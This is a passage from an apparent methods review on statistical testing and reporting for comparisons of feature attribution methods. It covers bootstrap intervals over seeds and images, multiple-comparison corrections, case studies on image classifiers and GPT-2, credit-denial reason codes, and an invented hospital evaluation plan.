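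The usual tests for paired differences are the t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The t-test checks whether the mean difference is zero. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones, so a few extreme images have less influence. Suppose A beats B on nine images by 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09, and loses the tenth by 0.65. The mean difference is −0.02, which favours B, but the ranks add up to 45 for A and 10 for B, which favours A. Both results are valid, but the mean is more useful for judging total error, and the ranks for judging what to expect on a typical image.

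### Resampling images and seeds

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The evaluator draws 2,000 images at random, with replacement, from a set of 2,000, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the mean difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Playing the network backward* does this 10,000 times and uses the same resampled images for every method, which keeps the comparison paired. It resamples only images, so its intervals apply only to the networks it tested. Recursive ROAR's intervals, by contrast, come from five seeds.

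To cover both sources, Sellam and colleagues resample the seeds and the test examples separately in each repetition, then average over every combination of the two. They used this method to ask whether training BERT from scratch on the pronoun-swapped texts reduced the gender association more than the short extra training did. They had 25 copies of each kind and 60 occupations as test examples. The difference was about 0.07 in each analysis:

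| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only seeds would have reported a clear improvement. The standard errors, calculated from the p-values, are roughly 0.027 for seeds, 0.041 for occupations and 0.057 for both. The two-term formula gives 0.050 for both. The difference may arise because occupations respond differently to different seeds, which the formula leaves out. The small number of test examples was the bigger problem here, whereas in the invented case it was the number of seeds.

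The bootstrap is unreliable with very few seeds. For five copies in the invented case, it would typically give a margin of about 0.033 instead of 0.051, because resampling five values understates their spread and ignores the uncertainty in estimating that spread from so few values. Sellam and colleagues prove that their method works when there are many seeds and many examples.

### Significant differences can be small

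With enough images, any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant. A's lead of 0.03 is only 0.15 standard deviations of the per-image differences (a Cohen's d of 0.15). If those differences are normally distributed, A does better on 56% of images. A doctor looking at one scan would gain little from switching to A, although the p-value on 2,000 scans would be tiny.

The same lead looks larger across seeds, with A having the better average score on about 77% of newly trained networks. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of probability and suggest 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. By their rule, one method is better if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and reaches above 75%. In simulations based on their accuracy experiments, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and reported false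 ones about 10% of the time. With 50 runs, their rule missed about 30% and reported false ones about 5% of the time. The threshold is a convention, and they did not test it on faithfulness scores.

A test can also check whether a difference exceeds a minimum size. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) do this in *CASE*, which introduces an attribution method meant to give different heatmaps for different classes. They compare the heatmaps for a network's top two classes on the same image and test whether the typical overlap between the most important pixels is below 50%. A test for any difference at all would have been too easy to pass, since two heatmaps are almost never identical.

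### Eight datasets against a random control

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) carried out one of the largest statistical comparisons of attribution methods. They tested 14 methods with 13 scores on eight datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images and one trained network per dataset. For each method and score, they used a Wilcoxon test to compare the results with those of a random heatmap for the same image. If the difference was significant, they reported the median difference as the effect size.

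On the smallest images, most methods beat the random control on nearly every score. On larger images, the results depended much more on the score. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse heatmaps, did well on some scores, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which produce finer ones, did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues rescaled the effect sizes so that the best method on each score always gets 1, even if it barely beats the random control, so the effect sizes show only which methods did better on a given score.

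They also measured how consistently each score ranks the methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, as Tomsett and colleagues had done on CIFAR-10. Alpha was low for most scores, though generally higher on MNIST and FashionMNIST than on the other datasets. Insertion was among the least consistent scores almost everywhere, and no faithfulness score was the most consistent on every dataset.

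A low alpha means that the average ranking is a poor guide to the ranking on any one image, but the average ranking can still be reliable. If A beats B on 56% of images, alpha for these two methods is only about 0.01, but 2,000 images are more than enough to establish that A wins more often. Alpha can be low because different methods suit different images or because the score is noisy.

Repeating the measurement on the same images can separate these explanations. Sensitivity-n depends on randomly chosen sets of pixels, so Gevaert and colleagues computed it 100 times for each of 256 images. On large photographs, much of the variation between images was noise from the random sets. Removing random sets of larger regions instead of pixels made the signal much clearer and also raised alpha.

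In a revised journal version, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) added three methods and replaced the Wilcoxon tests with paired t-tests and the medians with Cohen's d. They also compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images, so it takes longer to compute. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80% of images for most scores. The two methods were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images for almost every score.

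Gevaert and colleagues sensibly conclude that evaluators should test methods separately for each use. As with Meta-Rank, though, part of the reversal could come from the networks rather than the datasets.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The 2022 study ran about 1,400 tests against the random control, using a threshold of p < 0.01, and reported no correction for multiple comparisons. Even if no method were better than random, about 14 tests would be expected to come out significant by chance. That many false positives would not change the overall findings of a study in which most results are significant, but a single surprising result could be one of them.

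There are several ways to correct for this. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.035 and 0.20.

| Correction | How it works at the 5% level | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every p-value must be below 0.05 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | Every p-value must be below 0.05/5 | 1 |
| Holm | The smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails | 2 |
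| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest p-value that is at most 0.05 × its rank/5, and keep it and all smaller ones | 4 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false positive. Benjamini–Hochberg allows a small expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it finds more of them. The 2024 version of Gevaert and colleagues' study uses Bonferroni, *Playing the network backward* uses Holm, and Basu and Chakraborty use Benjamini–Hochberg for their random-set test.

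The evaluator also has to decide which comparisons to group when correcting for multiple tests. *Playing the network backward* corrects within each score separately, so a method tested on ten scores has ten chances of a false positive. None of these corrections can account for settings or methods that a researcher tried but left out of the paper.

### One draw of 20 features

A study of GPT-2 shows how much a conclusion can depend on a small random sample. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) attributed a prediction to features inside the model instead of words in the input. They took 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of many features. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features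 and used SHAP to measure each feature's importance to the classifier.

They then tested whether the important features also mattered to GPT-2. They raised the activation of one feature at a time and recorded how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of these changes. For this test they kept 116 features that the classifier used and that were active often enough.

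| Features tested | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw of 20 | −0.083 | about −0.51 to 0.37 |
| Ten random draws of 20, averaged | 0.264 | 0.149 to 0.382 |
| All 116 | 0.241 | about 0.06 to 0.41 |

(The first and last intervals use a standard approximation for correlations and are not in the paper.)

SHAP looks useless on the first draw alone. The appendix identifies that draw as seed 0, and none of the ten draws had a correlation closer to zero. A Wilcoxon test on the ten correlations gave p = 0.0039, the value that results when only the one closest to zero is negative. The other nine must therefore have been positive, which makes the first draw the least typical. The seed determined which features were tested, while GPT-2 and the autoencoder stayed the same in every draw.

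Xie and Al-Moubayed also pooled the individual tests from all ten draws, eight per draw, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. None of the 80 tests was significant after correction. This is compatible with the interval of 0.149 to 0.382, because each test uses only one draw of 20 features. To be the only significant result among 80 tests, a correlation on 20 features would have to reach about 0.7, which would almost never happen if the true correlation were near 0.25. The lack of significant results is therefore only weak evidence that SHAP is unfaithful here.

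The interval for the ten draws has the opposite problem, since it narrows as draws are added even when they reuse the same features. Ten draws of 20 would include about 99 of the 116 features, many of them several times. A thousand draws would make the interval extremely narrow without adding any features beyond those 116, just as more images cannot make up for a single training seed. The result on all 116 features is the better one to use. It remained significant after correction within its own group of tests (corrected p = 0.019), but the effect is small, since a correlation of 0.241 means that the attributions account for about 6% of the variation in the ranks.

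Duplicate tests can also make a finding look better supported than it is. With a linear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input give identical numbers. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests survived on all 116 features, but three of those four are the same result counted three times.

Noise of this kind also affects other studies of model internals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examined methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They found that a component's measured effect varied widely from input to input, even when they computed it exactly. Fast approximations added further noise. Small changes to the data or settings then led to very different circuits.

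### What a test against random leaves open

*Unifying VXAI* lists 15 papers that test whether explanations differ significantly from random or naive ones. Such a test is a useful minimum, but its results are easy to overinterpret. One example is Kechyn's *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), which explains a neural network's grocery sales forecasts. Kechyn picked 30 of the network's 174,685 sales series at random. For each, he removed the days and promotion records in order of attributed importance and measured how much faster the forecast changed than when he removed them in random order. He also ran the reverse test, insertion.

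| Test | Mean gap to random | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The gaps are too large to be sampling noise. The 95% interval for the deletion gap is about 0.13 to 0.31. Kechyn drew the 30 series at random, so they are enough to conclude that the attributions beat a random order on average across all the series, for this network and this replacement value.

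Individual series can depart substantially from the average, as Kechyn notes. If the gaps are normally distributed, the attributions would do worse than random on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test.

Repeating the evaluation with five seeds gave nearly the same results, but the seeds only changed the background examples that SHAP uses for comparison. The forecasting network was the same each time, so the results do not show what would happen after retraining. The test also seems to have scored SHAP's ranking instead of the proposed method's, because it ranks individual inputs and depends on SHAP's background, whereas the proposed method reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order. The paper says it keeps SHAP for other analyses.

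A random order is also easy to beat. Sales forecasts usually depend heavily on the last few weeks, so a ranking that put the most recent days first might beat it too, without using the network. For images, Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as a tougher control. Song and colleagues' randomly placed rectangle would be the equivalent in retraining tests.

Testing each method against a random baseline can't establish that one method is better than another. Suppose A beats random by 0.030 and B by 0.015, each with a standard error of 0.010. A is significantly better than random and B is not. But if the two errors are independent, the difference between A and B is 0.015 with a standard error of 0.014, which is well within noise. The evaluator has to test the difference between the methods directly. Williamson and colleagues remove the top 5% of pixels under each method, then use a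 paired t-test to compare the drops in confidence on the same images.

If that direct test finds no significant difference, the methods may still differ, because the sample may be too small to detect the difference. To claim that two methods are equally good, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it, as the VMamba study did with a margin of 0.10.

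### A precise answer to the wrong question

An interval describes how much a result would vary if the evaluator repeated the experiment with the same settings. If a setting favours one method, every repetition will favour it too. Suppose that the invented comparison used black as the replacement value, and that A would trail B by 0.02 with blur. With 20 seeds and black, the interval for A's lead runs from 0.009 to 0.051, which excludes both zero and the blur result of −0.02. Adding seeds and images would make the evaluator more confident in the result for black, but it wouldn't reveal that blur reverses it.

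In the GPT-2 study, Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a small nonlinear network to predict sentiment and tested SHAP's attributions for it on all 116 features. When they changed the features at every word of the review, the correlation was 0.210, which was not significant after correction (p = 0.126). When they changed them only at the last word, where SHAP had measured them, the correlation was 0.279, which was significant (corrected p = 0.0088). The second version matches the attribution more closely, but neither p-value shows which version to trust.

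A high correlation between scores can also make a setting look harmless when it changes the ranking of methods. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between deletion scores that used the mean colour as the replacement and scores that used blur. They advised evaluators to choose one suitable replacement instead of measuring many. But they calculated the correlation across images for each method, then averaged over methods. Images that easily lose their predicted class with one replacement tend to lose it easily with the other, which is enough to produce a high correlation. If switching to blur raised all of method A's scores by 0.05 and left method B's unchanged, the correlation would stay the same even if the switch reversed their ranking.

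## What should an evaluation fix, vary and report?

Some researchers average scores over many evaluation settings, some look for a replacement value or a model that makes the choice of settings matter less, and some choose one setting because it fits the purpose of the explanation.

### Averaging over many tests

Averaging makes most sense when nobody knows what the explanations will be for. The developers of a software library, for example, have to pick a default attribution method without knowing how people will use it. A method that does well in many tests is a safer default than one that scores best in a single test. Wickstrøm and colleagues average ranks over evaluation settings, and Duan and colleagues combine them over datasets, networks and removal orders. Klein and colleagues ran the broadest evaluation, with 7,560 combinations of attribution method, score, dataset and network.

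For each score, they take the median result over the inputs, average these medians over datasets and networks, and rank the methods. They then report the mean and standard deviation of each method's ranks over all the scores. A method ranked 3, 3, 4 and 4 has the same mean rank as one ranked 1, 1, 6 and 6, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.5 because the second method's rank depends heavily on the score.

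Klein and colleagues also tested whether their scores for faithfulness, stability and simplicity agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. On images, the scores agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Gradient×Input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. The mean rank therefore summarizes KernelSHAP's results fairly well but DeepLIFT's poorly.

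Even this benchmark leaves some settings untested, because Klein and colleagues chose each score's own settings once per dataset. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several replacement values in any comparison that uses faithfulness scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two replacement values for similar reasons.

### Making the choice matter less

A better fill for masked pixels, or a model better suited to masked inputs, would leave less variation to average over. Picard and colleagues attempt the first by computing replacement images for each network. Training classifiers on masked inputs before deploying them is meant to achieve the second. When either works, the evaluator no longer has to guess how much of a score comes from the model's reaction to black squares.

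Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that such a test can be stable. They varied three settings of F-Fidelity, their score based on a fine-tuned copy of the model, on 400 coloured handwritten digits. The settings included the number of random draws and the limit on how much the test removes. F-Fidelity recovered a known order of explanations almost equally well across these settings. But they used only one small dataset and did not vary the replacement value in this check.

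Even with a perfect fill, the evaluator would have to choose a removal order. In the boat example, the two orders would still favour different heatmaps. The choice depends on whether the explanation should identify the patches that are necessary for the model's prediction or those that are sufficient for it.

### Justifying a setting from its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such decisions belong to the definition of faithfulness itself. They consider the general definition incomplete because a heatmap or a list of words does not come with a definite claim about the model. Each score completes it in its own way. They write a score for explanation $e$ of input $x$ as

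$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the model's output for the class in question, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. They rebuilt eight existing scores in this form, including these four:

| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
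|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Inputs without the top-ranked features | Drop in output | Mean |
| Insertion | Inputs with only the top-ranked features | Output | Mean |
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted drop, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random sets of features | Drop in output, paired with the summed attributions | Correlation |

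Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight define different quantities, so an evaluator can't choose between them by accuracy alone. The reasons for choosing one can come from the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it, or the purpose it serves. They leave open whether the replacement value is part of the definition or only a matter of measurement, and the answer may differ from case to case. This gap is significant because the replacement value strongly affects rankings.

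Their test case is the notice a US lender must send when it denies someone credit. The notice must state the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP. The method takes the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and divides it among factors such as credit history and recent inquiries. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

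The choice of reference profile can change the reasons. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.5 for each missed payment and by 0.05 for each percentage point of card utilisation, the share of a credit limit in use. The applicant has three missed payments and 60% utilisation.

| Reference profile | Missed payments | Utilisation | Share of missed payments | Share of utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
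| P, barely approved | 1 | 50% | **1.0** | 0.5 |
| Q, barely approved | 2 | 40% | 0.5 | **1.0** |
| R, easily approved | 0 | 10% | 1.5 | **2.5** |

The bank's researchers used a strong profile like R in their illustration, though their procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues make a good case for a profile close to the approval boundary. The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. The regulation's official interpretation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. But its other example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a borderline reference but don't require one.

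Deciding how to treat factors that act together is harder. In another of their examples, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Delinquency raises the log-odds by 3 on its own, and inquiries raise them by 2.5.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | **4** |
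| High utilisation | 2 | **4** |
| Delinquency | **3** | 3 |
| Inquiries | **2.5** | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help fails in a different case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither gets any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against using Baseline Shapley here but does not show which method should replace it.

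The case study justifies the reference profile used in the comparisons but leaves the other parts of the score, the assessment and the aggregation, for future work. This is still more than most evaluations offer, since a lender that follows the argument can explain why it did not use R.

### Combining the three approaches

Averaging over settings can bring back a comparison that the evaluator had good reason to exclude. The average shares for P and R are 1.25 for missed payments and 1.5 for utilisation, so utilisation becomes the main reason. In this linear model, averaging is the same as comparing the applicant with someone who has half a missed payment and 30% utilisation. That comparison doesn't answer the question about borderline applicants or the one about strong applicants.

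But even a good justification usually leaves more than one setting to choose from. P and Q are equally risky and equally close to the boundary, yet they give opposite main reasons. A lender that justified using a borderline reference but tested only P would miss this disagreement. Averaging the results for P and Q gives each factor 0.75, which is a good reason to name both in the notice. The average is useful here because the purpose had already narrowed the set of references.

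An evaluator can therefore fix the settings that the evaluation's purpose determines and vary the rest. A better fill or a model trained on masked inputs is worth the effort when the main setting can't distinguish explanations from a random control, as happened with black patches on ResNets and breast scans.

### What existing checklists leave out

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for studies that report attributions. It covers the attribution thoroughly but has gaps when the aim is to compare methods:

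| Items | What authors should report | What a comparison also needs |
|---|---|---|
| R3, R4 | The attribution method's reference value and its definition of an absent feature | The replacement value in the faithfulness test |
| R7 | Samples, random seeds and variance of the attribution | Training seeds |
| R8 | A sanity check with randomised model weights or training labels | A random control in the faithfulness test |
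| R9 | At least one faithfulness score and one stability score | The score's settings, the number of inputs and an interval |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply | Whether they change the ranking |

One of their two filled-in examples is Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, with an insertion score of 0.74. The entry gives the blur width of the method's baseline image. It omits the insertion test's starting image, the step size and the score for a random ordering, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

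The other example explains a credit model and states under R7 that the attributions have no sampling error because the computation is exact. That is true for this one model. Under R10, it also reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. Correlated features like these can swap places in the attribution ranking when a lender retrains its model. Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training among the open problems, but their checklist does not include it.

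The sanity check in R8 tests whether a heatmap changes, as it should, when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Passing this check proves little. In experiments by Stassin and colleagues, a heatmap of random numbers scored well because it changes every time it is generated.

Other standards fill some of the gaps. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a card for papers that introduce a new score. It has fields for how a method could score well without giving a better explanation and for when the score is known to fail, but none for training seeds, intervals, or whether high or low is good. Their own card for the deletion test treats a high area under the curve as good, although a lower area is better in the version they cite, by Petsiuk and colleagues. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes another card, with one part describing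 the explanation method and another scoring it.

The best guidance on uncertainty comes from outside attribution research. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist to state which source of variation their error bars capture, such as the initial weights or the data split. *Regional Explanations* (2026), an attribution paper, reproduces this checklist item. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends at least 10 seeds per configuration, or 30 if the effect is small.

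*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) shows how to report variation from the data draw and from probe training separately. For each configuration, the researchers drew the audit data eight times and trained eight probes on each draw. They calculated a confidence interval from the eight per-draw averages and reported the variation between probes as a standard deviation. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the intervals narrower by a median factor of 2.1.

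Nobody appears to have counted how many attribution papers report training seeds or intervals. Older counts for machine learning in general are low. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found the phrase "confidence interval" in 11 of the 194 papers accepted at a major conference in 2017, and terms for significance tests in 11 others. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) found confidence intervals in 32% of the papers it reviewed and formal tests against a baseline in 3%. None of the papers with intervals explained the calculation or cited a source for it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) examined a different omission and found that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI include evidence from human evaluation.

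### A worked example

Suppose a hospital retrains its X-ray classifier several times a year and wants to choose between attribution methods A and B. Radiologists will use the heatmaps to see which regions a diagnosis depends on. This purpose favours removing the most relevant regions first and replacing them with healthy tissue. The plan to retrain means that the test has to cover several training seeds. A report could look like this, with invented results:

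| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For networks trained with the hospital's procedure, A is better than B at finding the regions that a prediction depends on |
| Main setting, fixed before scoring | Deletion with the most relevant patches first, 14×14-pixel patches, 16 equal steps until the scan is empty, average healthy scan as the fill |
| Smallest lead that matters | 0.01 |
| Settings varied | Three fills (healthy average, image mean, blur), two patch sizes (14 and 28 pixels) and both removal orders, in all 12 combinations |
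| Tuning | The same number of attempts for A and B, on the same separate scans |
| Trained networks | 10 seeds with the same training data |
| Inputs | 500 random test scans, the same ones for every network |
| Controls | Random patch order, and a fixed blob in the centre |
| Deletion scores (low is good) | A 0.31, B 0.36, blob 0.44, random order 0.52 |
| A's lead | 0.05, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.08 that covers both networks and scans |
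| Reversals | 3 of 12 settings, all with blur |

The hospital should also publish A's lead in every setting. Positive numbers favour A under both removal orders:

| Fill | Most relevant first, 14 pixels | Most relevant first, 28 pixels | Least relevant first, 14 pixels | Least relevant first, 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy average | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Image mean | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
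| Blur | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

A's lead averages 0.015, but B tends to do better with blur. If each interval extends about 0.03 either way, only the −0.04 difference is clearly below zero, and it would not be significant after correcting for 12 comparisons, though the whole blur row is lower than the others. Blur keeps a region's overall brightness but removes its fine detail, so B may be better at finding fine detail that matters. The hospital can choose A for its stated purpose, but it should limit the claim to fills that erase the region.

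This evaluation takes about 4.1 million network runs. Each scan needs one run before removal, then 16 runs for each of four removal orders (A, B and the two controls) in each of 12 settings, or 769 in all. For 500 scans and 10 networks, that is 3.8 million runs. The heatmaps add another 255,000 if A needs one run per heatmap and B needs 50. At 1,000 runs per second, all of these take just over an hour. Training the 10 networks takes longer, at 40 hours if each takes four.

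The choice of score can increase the computation needed. Gevaert and colleagues used 1,000 random draws per image for infidelity, which would add 5 million runs here. Scores that recompute the heatmap many times can take far more computation. Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours, with five jobs in parallel on one graphics card, to measure the stability of a single method.

To save money, the hospital could train five networks instead of ten. If A's lead has a standard deviation of 0.03 across networks and 0.20 across scans, the interval for the main setting widens to about 0.005 to 0.095, which still excludes zero but no longer excludes leads too small to matter. The hospital could also run the other 11 settings on only 100 of the scans, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses 1,000 images for faithfulness and 100 for the scores that take more computation. Together, these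 changes reduce the total to about 640,000 runs and 20 hours of training. The intervals for the other settings would then be too wide to confirm a reversal, but the hospital could use all 500 scans to rerun any setting where a reversal seemed possible.

Changing one setting at a time would take fewer runs, but here it would miss every reversal. Blur alone reduces A's lead to 0.01, and B moves ahead only when the evaluator also changes the patch size or the removal order.

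A hospital that can't afford to retrain its classifier for the evaluation can still test all 12 settings on the current one, with about 410,000 runs. It would then have to limit its claim to that classifier and repeat the test after the next retraining.
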